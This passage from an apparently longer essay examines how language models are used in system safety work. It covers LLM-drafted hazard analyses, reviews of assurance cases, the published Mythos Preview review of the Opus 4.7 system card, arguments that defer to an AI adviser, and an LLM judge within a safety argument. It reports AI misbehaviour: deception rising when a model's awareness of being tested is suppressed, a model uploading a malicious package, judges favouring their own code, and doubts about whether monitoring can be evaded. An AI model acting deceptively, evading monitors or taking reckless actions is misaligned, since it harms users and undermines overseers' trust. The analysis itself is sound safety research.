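- Premise: all identified hazards for system X are addressed.
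- Conclusion: system X is acceptably safe.

For the insulin pump described earlier, the premise becomes eight claims, one for each listed hazard. Even if all eight are true, a ninth hazard may make the pump unsafe. Yuan and Kelly's first critical question for this argument is therefore how complete the list is. The second is how accurate each hazard is, and the third is whether the developer has controlled the hazards adequately.

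Yuan and Kelly expect developers to answer the first two questions by citing their engineers' experience and their use of standard techniques. If a model wrote the list and the engineers only checked it, their experience is evidence that each item is accurate. It is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because they didn't search for hazards themselves.

### The first experiments with ChatGPT

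Diemert and Weber described three versions of the water heater to ChatGPT, adding valves and then a second control loop. They asked it 78 questions, such as whether sending the enable signal too early could make the water exceed 90°C. Both researchers had experience with STPA, and they labelled every word of the replies as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

Of the 78 replies, 50 (64%) contained something useful and 46 (59%) contained an error. By word count, about 35% of the text was useful, 38% was correct but not useful, and 27% was incorrect. The incorrect share rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex one, which was still much simpler than most real systems.

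Some replies gave the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but explained that this valve doesn't affect the temperature. It does, because the incoming water mixes with the water in the tank. Diemert and Weber found that reviewing the explanations, including wrong ones, often led them to insights of their own, so they think their figures may understate how useful the replies were.

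The experiment did not test completeness, because Diemert and Weber chose all the questions. They also ended each description of the heater with the sentence "There are no more dangerous events". In earlier trials without that sentence, ChatGPT had suggested other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, did compare ChatGPT's lists of UCAs with lists by human experts. They used published analyses of two systems: automatic emergency braking in cars, and a system that adjusts electricity use to match supply. They tried three ways of working:

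- The experts asked ChatGPT for a complete analysis in one go.
- They prompted it one step at a time, without questioning its answers.
- They studied each answer, added their own knowledge and then wrote the next question.

The one-off analysis found some new UCAs but missed some that the human experts had listed. Both step-by-step methods found everything on the human lists and more, and the third method found the most. This is encouraging, but experts and the model worked together in the third method, so its results can't show how much the model would miss alone. The human lists were also already public, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

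Qi and colleagues then tested three prompt styles on 38 control actions from the electricity system. A prompt written for STPA raised the share of correct UCAs by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than a prompt based on general advice about writing prompts. A reviewer would find fewer errors in the STPA-specific draft and might prefer it for that reason, even though it left out more.

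### What newer studies measured

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel braking system from the official STPA handbook and asked it for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the UCAs correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The score for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The prompt included hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, including a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to hazards like these. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these ratings by arguing that a scenario can be valid without being linked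 to a UCA, but they had defined incorrect scenarios as including those that don't pertain to the system or its environment. Counting the 22 as not useful lowers the useful share from 98% to 54%.

A score of 39 out of 50 also does not measure how many UCAs GPT-4o missed. The model produced 50 because the prompt asked for 50, and it would presumably have produced 30 or 80 if asked.

Tetteh and colleagues tried to make omissions less likely. Once a model has drafted the control structure, ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of UCA. The model has to fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies, so it can't skip the "wrong duration" slot for the enable signal. But the software creates slots only for what is in the control structure, and the model drafted that too. If the model left out the inflow valve, the valve would have no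 slots.

The length of the analysis depended heavily on the model. For a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Since every control action gets four slots, the longer lists must come from larger control structures, fewer slots marked "not applicable", or both. Tetteh and colleagues had no expert lists for these systems, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o missed real UCAs or Claude Sonnet 4 included spurious ones.

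They also ran the tool on itself. They had analysed tools of this kind and derived eight rules for running them, such as logging every call to the model and treating the system description as untrusted input. They then searched the tool's analysis of itself for wording that matched each rule. Two Claude models together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. This experiment comes closest of the recent ones to testing for omissions, although a keyword search can count a passing mention as a finding. The result suggests that weaker models can leave out much of what matters while still producing about a hundred UCAs.

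The most recent comparison with experts, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers a different method. It used 3,000 cases from the car industry in which certified safety engineers had analysed what would happen if a car accelerated unexpectedly. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, described the resulting hazard and then rated how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. ISO 26262 combines these ratings into a risk level, from QM, which requires no special safety measures, through A to D, the strictest.

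Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 on naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 on whether the chain of events fitted the particular situation. A model judge gave these scores, which correlated strongly with engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 outputs. The best macro-F1 on the risk level was only 0.26. A few fixed rules based on speed, weather and distance did better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

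Wu and colleagues gave the models the same malfunction in every case, so they did not test whether a model could identify it unprompted. None of these newer studies compares the hazards a model misses with those an expert team misses. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, names hazard coverage as an open challenge and calls for tests against expert reference analyses. Such analyses would still be an imperfect standard, because experts also miss hazards and often divide the same system into different parts.

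### Walton's questions put to a draft

Answering Walton's expertise question requires the model's record on this kind of task. The available records mostly show how many of the items a model listed were right. A company could build a better record by testing a model on past projects with known hazards, including those discovered after an accident, and counting how many it finds. The company would have to choose projects that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

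The field question matters because a model may have plenty of information about water heaters in general but none about this one. The resulting drafts list hazards that would fit any similar product. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front, leaving out the distance, which affects whether the driver has time to react. An engineer can test whether a draft is generic by adding an unusual feature to the description, such as a tank that also feeds a dishwasher, and checking whether the draft changes.

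To decide whether a draft expresses the model's opinion, a reviewer needs to see the prompt too. A list of 50 unsafe control actions means something different if the prompt asked for 50, and a list with one hazard means little if the prompt ruled out others. Even "not applicable" may not be a judgment. When DeepSeek-V3's output for eight slots was cut off, Tetteh and colleagues' tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". The tool's records identify these entries, but someone reading only the finished table might not notice that the output was cut off.

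A model's draft is less trustworthy if it is systematically biased. Wu and colleagues found that models gave the lowest risk level, QM, to 15% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. That share rose to 41% when the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Anyone who relied on these ratings would have treated many real risks as needing no special measures. A company might also worry that a model would be more lenient toward a product built from the same model. Tetteh and colleagues found no sign of this in one small comparison, where the two Claude models covered all eight rules both for the tool they were running and for someone else's code review tool.

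Running the model again helps check its consistency, and any new hazard in the second draft shows that the first was incomplete. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini analysed Tetteh and colleagues' tool three times without special instructions, they produced an average of 143 UCAs, with a standard deviation of 26. With the full set of instructions, the average was 97 and the standard deviation was 2.3. The more repeatable analyses were also shorter, and some of the UCAs they left out may have been real. As with verdicts, agreement between runs or between models doesn't show that an analysis is complete, because they can all overlook the same hazard.

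Reviewers can easily ask for evidence for each item in a draft, but not for items the draft omits. Drafts can also contain invented details, such as a pressure valve that the heater doesn't have or a safety standard that doesn't exist. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* proposes linking every item to its source, such as a requirement or design element, and having an expert inspect that source and record a decision. Instructions to the model also help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as made-up citations and overconfidence, and adding 21 rules to the prompt raised the share that the model handled fully safely from 10% to 80%. One rule requires a statement that the analysis may be incomplete, which warns reviewers that items may be missing but doesn't help them find those items.

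### Reviewers who start from the draft

A reviewer could find the hazards missing from the draft, but reading the draft first may make this harder. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives four reasons. The draft's categories shape what she looks for, and checking its items leaves less time to search for others. If she thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft, she may doubt herself. Her managers may also give her less time for the review because they saw the model finish in minutes.

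Siddique puts these effects into a formula. For a single reviewer, it amounts to:

share of hazards found = a + (1 − a) × s × h

Here a is the share of hazards that the model finds, h is the share that the engineer would find alone, and s is the fraction of her ability to find other hazards that remains after she has read the draft. Siddique supposes that the model finds 65% and the engineer would find 85% alone, and his assumptions about the four effects imply an s of about 0.10. Together they would find 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the draft had no effect on her, they would find 95%. She has to retain more than about two thirds of her ability (s of about 0.67) for them to find more together than she would alone.

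Siddique acknowledges that these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured s for safety engineers. A value of 0.10 seems too pessimistic. One assumption behind it is that an engineer who spends 30% of her time searching finds 30% of what she otherwise would, but people usually find more in the first hour of a search than in the last.

The existing measurements come from other fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and in monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The systems in those studies didn't use AI, but a hazard missing from a model's draft is the same kind of problem.

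*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgment because the advice was wrong. In another 29, good advice corrected their mistake. Time pressure didn't make the experts drop correct judgments more often, but when they did, it seemed to make the effects on their estimates worse.

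The seven per cent figure is less reassuring than it may sound, because it measures only how often people accept bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these errors of commission from errors of omission, in which people miss what the system didn't flag. The experts in the pathology study had also formed their own view first, unlike a reviewer who begins with a draft.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking whether limescale could make a thermometer give a false reading is much easier than thinking of that possibility, but checking that a list of hazards is complete takes about as much work as writing it.

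### Adding the model to a human analysis

The best argument for using drafts is that an engineer can dismiss an irrelevant UCA in a few minutes, whereas a missed hazard can kill people. A list that is one fifth wrong may therefore still be worth using. Human lists also have gaps. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had a model check which hazards could lead to which losses, it found links that the STPA handbook had left out, such as the link between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to a non-patient.

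At five minutes each, Claude Sonnet 4's 183 UCAs would take about 15 hours to review. If the engineers take those hours from their own search, the company may end up with a longer list that covers fewer of the real hazards.

The argument therefore holds when the model adds to an independent human analysis. The engineers finish their own list and save a dated copy before they see the draft, then add any hazards from the draft that they agree with. The combined list is at least as complete as theirs alone would have been, provided they have as much time as they would without the model and don't delete a hazard just because the draft lacks it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that supports this order, since people who decide before they see an AI recommendation rely on it less. However, the company saves no time on finding hazards, and saving time may be why it wanted the model.

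The engineers could give the model their list and ask what is missing, but Siddique warns that it may then follow their way of dividing up the system. If the model works only from the system description, the overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

estimated total = engineers' hazards × model's hazards / hazards on both lists

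Suppose the engineers find 40 real hazards, the model finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are still missing.

The estimate assumes that the model is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the engineers found it. In practice, obvious hazards will appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The company should therefore read an estimate of four missing hazards as "probably at least four". If the engineers saw the model's draft before writing their list, the overlap can't be used for this estimate. An assessor can't tell from a finished hazard table which list came first, so the company needs to keep the dated copy of the engineers' own list.

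## Models that review or vouch for a safety case

After a company has listed its hazards and collected its evidence, somebody has to check the argument that connects them. The company can ask a model to look for weak steps. It can also ask a model to vouch for a finished document, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Some researchers expect that developers may eventually rely on a model's assurance that a system is safe.

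### Looking for weak steps

Reviewing a safety case by hand is slow. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may comment mainly on the presentation and neglect the reasoning.

The GSN standard's review process has four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the diagram follows the rules of the notation and has enough detail for a reader to follow, and then tries to defeat the argument. The reviewer can check the notation with only the diagram and the rulebook, but often needs knowledge of the system that isn't in the document to defeat the argument.

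Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, which also cover the problems a reviewer might find and possible fixes. They used these rules to write prompts for four models, which reviewed safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models sometimes invented details or made comments too generic to help a developer, and the researchers conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. The three measures assess the quality of the written review, but a coherent, informative review can still miss a fault that makes the system dangerous.

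A narrower task is to suggest defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, if a developer claims that a drone has enough charge for its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it for every defeater it could find. They used 61 claims about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and six about a drone's battery. Human analysts had already written 103 defeaters for the collider claims and 20 for the drone claims.

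The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. When the researchers asked for more drone defeaters, it produced five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging interference, such as the bird attacks that sometimes occur.

GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that challenged a claim's hidden assumptions. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts questioned whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 missed this defeater. Such omissions are worrying because hidden assumptions can be fatal. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, relied on the assumption that past data on fuel leaks still applied after the RAF had modified the aircraft.

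GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models may be better at this. The experiment also doesn't show how much work the suggestions would create. Gohar and Lutz mention that some were redundant or far-fetched, including defeaters about budget constraints, but they don't say how many.

Even an excellent reviewer can find only the problems that the document reveals. If the company with the 10,000 replies pasted its safety case into a model's prompt, the output might well include a question about the judge's accuracy. But the model couldn't detect that the company had tried five prompts for the judge and kept the most lenient one, unless the company had disclosed that in the document.

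### The NASA report

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical aviation systems at NASA, wanted to know whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about language models in certification. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveys 14 works on the subject. An assurance argument is the argument in a safety case, or in a similar case about security or reliability. Seven of the works used models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic.

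Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the method worked. Graydon and Lehman sort these tests into three overlapping kinds:

- Knowledge checks quizzed a model about a notation, for example by asking whether a parent element can have several children.
- Replication checks compared a model's output with arguments or defeaters that people had already written.
- Comparative studies looked for the best model or prompt, usually by comparing outputs with human work in the same way.

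Graydon and Lehman found all this evidence weak. The answers to the quizzes are in manuals that anyone can read online, and knowing the rules of a notation doesn't make someone good at arguing. The material for the replication checks came from papers published before the models' training cut-off, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen. It also consisted of small academic examples, which leave out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that no study has shown that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments in any field.

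The point about training data applies to the collider experiment but less to the drone case, which Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written. The model did about as well on both. However, six claims about a battery are far from a full safety case, so Graydon and Lehman's conclusion still holds.

Their other main concern is the people who would supervise the model. Someone who used to write arguments would now check them, and nobody knows how well people do this different task. People may also think less about the work when a tool makes it quicker. Graydon and Lehman therefore want experiments that test how well the whole system performs, including the people. They list 14 research questions, such as whether reviewers would still notice evidence against a claim and what would happen to the total cost of certification. They doubt that the savings would be large, because a model mostly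 saves typing and the expensive part of a safety argument is thinking it through.

They also suggest a cheaper alternative to the model. If models have absorbed common patterns of defeaters from their training data, an organisation could give its reviewers the same patterns as a checklist. The critical questions that Yuan and Kelly attach to their schemes are roughly such a checklist, though nobody has shown that those help either. A useful experiment would give three groups of reviewers realistic safety cases with planted faults. One group would work unaided, one with a checklist and one with a model. Scores for a model's reviews can't replace this comparison, because a good review is of little use if its reader stops looking for other faults.

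Supporters of these tools mostly hope to do better than fallible people, a motive Graydon and Lehman found in 12 of the 14 works they surveyed. They found the hope of saving money in six. A talk to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argued that safety cases can be large, informal and prone to error, and that language models make it cheap to analyse informal arguments. Parasoft, which sells software testing tools and so has a commercial interest in the question, responded to the NASA report by arguing that models can draft safety documents usefully if developers confine them to verifiable sources. That condition is sensible because it would make invented evidence easier to catch, but an argument's conclusion may not follow even if every sentence has a genuine source.

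Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, takes a position between the two. He points out that under British nuclear safety principles, an organisation uses its safety case to show that it understands its plant. Some of the struggle to produce one is therefore useful, because people come to understand the system by working on the argument. If a model removes this struggle, the company's engineers could understand the system less well, even if the document is better.

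Bloomfield also ran small experiments. In one, Gemini Pro translated 285 real safety claims into simple logical statements that software could process. It preserved the meaning of 87% of them, but altered or lost part of the meaning of the other 36. For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". Translating the statements back into English exposed many such losses, but it can miss others because a mistake in the first translation may carry through the second unchanged.

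In another experiment, he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims in a project report. The two lists covered similar risks, but each contained some that the other lacked. He estimated from a list of 40 defeaters that there were about 70 in all, using a method ecologists use to count fish. He calls this figure speculative, and it is probably too low because, as he notes, models with common training data are not independent. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, although they did find its general class. He thought the exercise helped his understanding, but warned that it was "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thinking.

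The evidence therefore best supports using a model to raise extra objections after human reviewers have written down their own. If the model reports no serious problems, that is not yet a reason to accept the safety case, because nobody has measured how often such reports are right.

### Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.7 system card

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Nine days later it released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a system card. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, which assesses whether Opus 4.7 behaves as its developer intends, and access to relevant staff discussions on Slack. It asked Mythos Preview to compare the two and report any material misrepresentations or missing concerns, then printed the reply in the card. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*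 (2026), a blog post about the card, describes this section as the most unexpected.

Mythos Preview answered that the section "is a fair summary". It named the three concerns that had received most attention inside the company, and said that the section disclosed them all:

- Opus 4.7 showed more awareness that it was being tested.
- When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased more than that of recent models had.
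- It did worse than earlier models on some categories of misuse.

In its reply, Mythos Preview also criticized some bullet points at the top of the section as "milder" than the detailed text below them or than the language researchers had used during the work. It added that staff had written the assessment under "real time pressure" and would have liked longer to resolve open questions, especially about the model's awareness of tests, and that there was less evidence from use inside Anthropic than for some earlier releases. It advised readers to weigh the conclusions with these limits in mind.

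This could easily pass for an expert's opinion that Opus 4.7 is safe. It is mainly an argument from position to know, which relies on a source's access to the facts:

- Mythos Preview could read the draft and many of the internal discussions.
- It said that the draft summarised the state of those discussions fairly.
- So, plausibly, the draft was a fair summary.

The conclusion is about a document. A reader who uses it to judge the safety of Opus 4.7 also has to assume that Anthropic's staff had noticed the important problems and understood them correctly, and Mythos Preview was not asked whether they had.

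Later events show how much this assumption can matter. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic later investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and judged the behaviour more serious than anything in those system cards. It was most concerned about an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for two newer models, citing uncertainty after the incidents. A reviewer that compares a card with staff discussions may correctly call the card fair even if staff have not yet discovered the worst behaviour.

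For the narrower claim about the document, the first thing to check is what the model could access. According to rentierdigital.xyz, a personal blog, Mythos Preview could read most internal Slack channels, including the majority of alignment discussions, and could direct other AI agents to help. That is far more than any outside reader could see, but a reviewer looking for omissions needs to see almost everything. Anthropic chose what the model could read, and somebody may have raised a concern in a meeting or in a channel the model couldn't read.

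The task also required some expertise. Anyone with access can check whether a concern appears in the draft, but deciding whether it is important enough to include takes judgment. A single review of one draft can't show how reliable the model's judgment is, but Anthropic could measure this by removing a real concern from each of 50 drafts, mixing them with unaltered drafts, and counting how often the model notices the omission.

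Trustworthiness is harder to assess. Anthropic built both models, and model judges sometimes favour outputs from related models. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, wrote the prompt, and decided to publish the answer. In the prompt, it told Mythos Preview that it would like the section to be broadly accurate, which hinted at the answer it hoped for, but it also asked directly for faults.

However, Anthropic acted against its own interest by publishing criticism of its work, so the model's remarks about time pressure and thin evidence are more persuasive than its overall verdict of fairness. But the remarks are fairly gentle, and a reader can't know whether Anthropic would have published a damning review. Anthropic could remove this doubt by committing in advance to publish the model's first answer to a fixed prompt, whatever it says.

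Readers can check one of the criticisms themselves. The blog post quotes the card's executive summary, which calls the increase in deception "modest overall". The detailed section also describes the effect as modest, but calls the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty may depend on circumstances that resemble a test. Mythos Preview complained about different summary bullets, but the contrast between summary and detail is similar. Only someone with access to the same Slack messages can confirm its claims about them. A second Claude model would add little if it had the same blind spots. An outside auditor who read a random sample of the discussions would add more.

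Anthropic has continued the practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, both include a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Repeated reviews could eventually establish a track record, if somebody goes back and checks whether each one missed a concern that staff had already raised. Without that check, readers may start to treat the section as a formality.

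### Deferring to an AI adviser

A developer might one day ask a model whether a system is safe, a question that Anthropic did not ask Mythos Preview. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, use the term "deference" for an argument that relies on the model's answer. The other three kinds of argument they consider are that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, and that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. They envisage developers using deference when AI systems are much more powerful and people may no longer be able to assess them well.

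The argument has two main premises, competence and trustworthiness:

- Competence: the AI adviser is good at judging whether systems like this one are safe.
- Trustworthiness: the adviser reports its judgment honestly.

If the adviser then asserts that the system is safe, the developer concludes that it plausibly is. This is Walton's argument from expert opinion, with answers to two of his critical questions added as premises. The other questions still apply. For example, the adviser may have meant that the system is safe with its current safeguards, and the developer may be planning to remove one.

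Competence is the easier premise to test. Researchers can train some models to have hidden faults, mix them with ordinary models, and score an adviser on how well it tells the two apart. This would give the developer an error rate, though it could be too low, because the faults researchers know how to plant may differ from those that arise by accident.

An obvious objection is that the trustworthiness premise requires the same assurance that the argument was supposed to supply. If the developer can't tell whether a powerful model is honest, it can't tell whether the adviser is. If it has a reliable way to tell, it could apply that method directly to the new system and might not need an adviser.

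A made-up example shows why a small doubt about honesty matters. Suppose 10% of new systems are dangerous, and an honest adviser is right 95% of the time about both dangerous and safe ones. Suppose also that in 2% of cases the adviser is deceptive and calls the system safe whether or not it is.

| Adviser | Chance that a system it calls safe is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Always honest, right 95% of the time | 0.6% |
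| Deceptive in 2% of cases, at random | 0.8% |
| Deceptive in 2% of cases, all with dangerous systems | 2.7% |
| As in the row above, but never wrong when honest | 2.2% |

If deception is unrelated to whether the system is dangerous, it adds little risk. It adds much more if it occurs only with dangerous systems, which could happen if the same training flaw affected both the adviser and the system. In that case, making the adviser more competent barely reduces the risk. Even an adviser that never makes an honest mistake leaves a risk of 2.2%, nearly four times the risk with the honest but fallible adviser in the first row.

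Clymer and colleagues' framework avoids circularity by treating trustworthiness as a separate category of argument, with its own kinds of evidence. A developer would have to establish that the adviser is trustworthy without relying on the adviser's word, and any use of the adviser's judgment in the safety case depends on that earlier step.

The earlier step might be easier for an adviser than for the system it assesses. An adviser only has to read documents and write answers, so the developer can withhold tools and permissions it could use to cause harm directly. The developer can also choose an older model that has been studied for longer, and use one well-tested adviser for many systems. However, an older model is usually less capable, so it may miss problems in a newer one. A stronger model might find those problems, but its honesty would be harder to establish. In the Opus 4.7 review,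 Anthropic used a stronger model to comment on a document about a weaker one.

The trustworthiness premise is difficult to support, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic argued in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected it if the model were coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued goals Anthropic didn't intend. In a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the author accepts that conclusion, but largely because they already thought it likely. They find the evidence for the assessment's reliability often weak, including the experiments meant to show that the model couldn't evade monitoring, and warn that the same gaps might invalidate assessments of future models.

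The Opus 4.7 experiment suggested that a model may be more honest when it recognises a test, so an adviser's good record in tests may overstate how honest it will be when a real release depends on its answer. An adviser might also mislead people without intending to. In its investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. An adviser that treated evidence of danger in the same way could sincerely call an unsafe system safe, and lie detection wouldn't catch the mistake.

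A developer needs much less trust in an AI model to act on its warning than to act on its reassurance. An engineer can test a warning that a system will leak passwords when asked in a certain way, but there may be no single test that would confirm that the system is safe.

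## Writing a model's judgment into a safety argument

The company with the 10,000 replies now has to include its judge's verdicts in a safety case that a regulator can question. If the regulator asks whether the judge is biased and the company has no answer, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The argument fails if the company has it, and otherwise stands until the regulator produces evidence of bias.

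### Who has to answer

In 2001, Chris Reed, who was developing a program for drawing arguments, asked Walton whether a diagram could show critical questions. Walton couldn't see how, because some questions defeat an argument as soon as they are asked, while others have no effect until the questioner backs them up.

Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical questions in computational models of legal argument*, sorted the six questions for expert opinion by who has to supply evidence when a question is raised. Expertise, field, opinion and backup evidence are unstated premises. A prosecutor who cites a medical examiner on a DNA match assumes that the examiner knows the subject, said something that supports the claim, and had evidence for it. If anyone asks, the prosecutor has to show these things. Trustworthiness and consistency are exceptions. A defence lawyer who suggests that the examiner is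 dishonest, or that other experts disagree with her, has to provide evidence of the dishonesty or disagreement.

Legal theories also disagree about how much evidence the challenger has to produce. Walton and Gordon give the example of a landlord who says she posted a letter warning a man that the lights on a stairway were broken. The law presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrives. The man says that he checks his post every day and never received the letter. One theory holds that any such evidence removes the presumption, while another requires him to show that the letter more likely than not never came.

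Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, explain the reasoning behind a later version of Gordon's model, which is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. It is easier to find one lie an expert has told than to prove that she has never lied.

The same principle puts the burden of proving a model judge's trustworthiness and consistency on the company. The company has the prompt, the labelled replies and the means to run the judge again, while the regulator may have only the safety case. It is also more reasonable to presume that a medical examiner is honest than that a model is unbiased. Researchers have found judges that approve insecure code because they have just written it, judges that change their verdicts when an exception moves to the top of a policy, and frontier judges that make many of the same mistakes as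 one another. These faults vary too much between models for published results to show whether the company's judge has them, so the company has to test it.

The company can't prove that its judge has no biases, but it can reasonably address a fixed list of known faults: leniency towards the assistant's own replies; sensitivity to apologies, endorsements and stated stakes; and changes of verdict across reruns and rewordings. It should also report how a second judge labels the replies and how far the two judges' errors overlap. For a fault that isn't on the list, the challenger should have to bring some evidence, but not much. For example, if two replies differ only in the user's dialect and get different verdicts, that should be enough to make the company run a test, because the test takes little work.

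### The argument for the 10,000 replies

In GSN, the top goal is the main claim, the strategy is the way the argument divides it into sub-goals, and the context fixes what the words refer to. Each branch ends in evidence. The company's fragment starts like this:

- Top goal: fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies are harmful.
- Context for the judge: one fixed version of the model, the full prompt and rubric, deliberate randomness switched off, and one run per reply.
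- Context for the replies: a random sample of 10,000 from a trial with adult volunteers.
- Strategy: argue from the judge's verdicts by answering each of Walton's six questions.

Suppose the company has the evidence below, most of which comes from the earlier calculations.

| Question | Sub-goal | Evidence that would meet it | What the company has | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The judge has a measured record | Verdicts on replies with known labels | Caught 160 of 200 harmful replies and passed 995 of 1,000 harmless ones | Met |
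| Field | The record covers every harm and user in the claim | Separate error rates for each | Caught 150 of 160 explicit harms but 10 of 40 manipulative ones; no replies to teenagers | Fails |
| Opinion | The verdicts imply a rate below 1% | A corrected rate with an upper limit below 1% | Estimate of 0.88%, upper limit of 1.4% | Fails |
| Trustworthiness | The judge isn't lenient towards this assistant | Error rates on the assistant's own replies | Error rates on other models' replies | Open |
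| Consistency | Reruns, rewordings and a second judge give similar results | Counts of changed verdicts | Moving an exception in the rubric raised the flags from 120 to 169 | Fails |
| Backup evidence | People have checked the verdicts against the replies | Blind readings of a random sample | 70 of 120 flags confirmed; 300 unflagged replies read and none harmful | Met |

A sub-goal fails if the company has checked it and found a problem, and stays open if nobody has checked. An open question about a human expert's trustworthiness would not defeat the argument. When the source is a model, the company has to answer that question, so the open sub-goal blocks the top claim just as the failed ones do.

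The table also depends on the company's standard of proof. Walton describes four standards, from a scintilla of evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the judge's measured error rates apply to these replies, the harm rate has roughly a 65% chance of being below 1%, which would meet a standard of "more likely than not" but nothing much stricter. Walton thinks authenticating the Getty kouros called for a high standard because forgers are clever. A chat assistant for the public probably needs one too. Walton and Gordon treat the choice of standard as open to argument between the parties, so the safety case should state which one it uses.

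The company can support this claim, though not its original one: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of the assistant's replies to adults, in conditions like those of the trial, are harmful as the rubric defines harm." The blind readings put the upper limit at about 1.7%, and rounding up to 2% leaves a little room for harms the readers missed.

In the new claim, the judge only sorts the replies into two piles. The limit comes from people reading replies from both piles, so it holds however bad the judge is, and the company no longer needs to show that the judge is unbiased or consistent. But the company does need to answer the six questions about the people who read the 420 replies, starting with whether they know enough about drug doses and suicidal teenagers to recognise harm.

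### What the record must hold

A later reader may want to repeat the verdicts or to challenge them. For that, the company has to keep:

- The judge's model version, provider, prompt, rubric and settings, the date of the run, and the code that turned the model's output into a label.
- All 10,000 replies, the conversations that led to them, and the method the company used to sample them.
- Every raw output, including refusals, errors and incomplete answers.
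- Each reader's own labels from before any discussion, including "Not sure", and the reader's qualifications.
- Every prompt and rubric the company tried and dropped, with the number of flags each produced.

A company would probably most like to leave out the last item, because it would show whether the company had picked the most lenient prompt.

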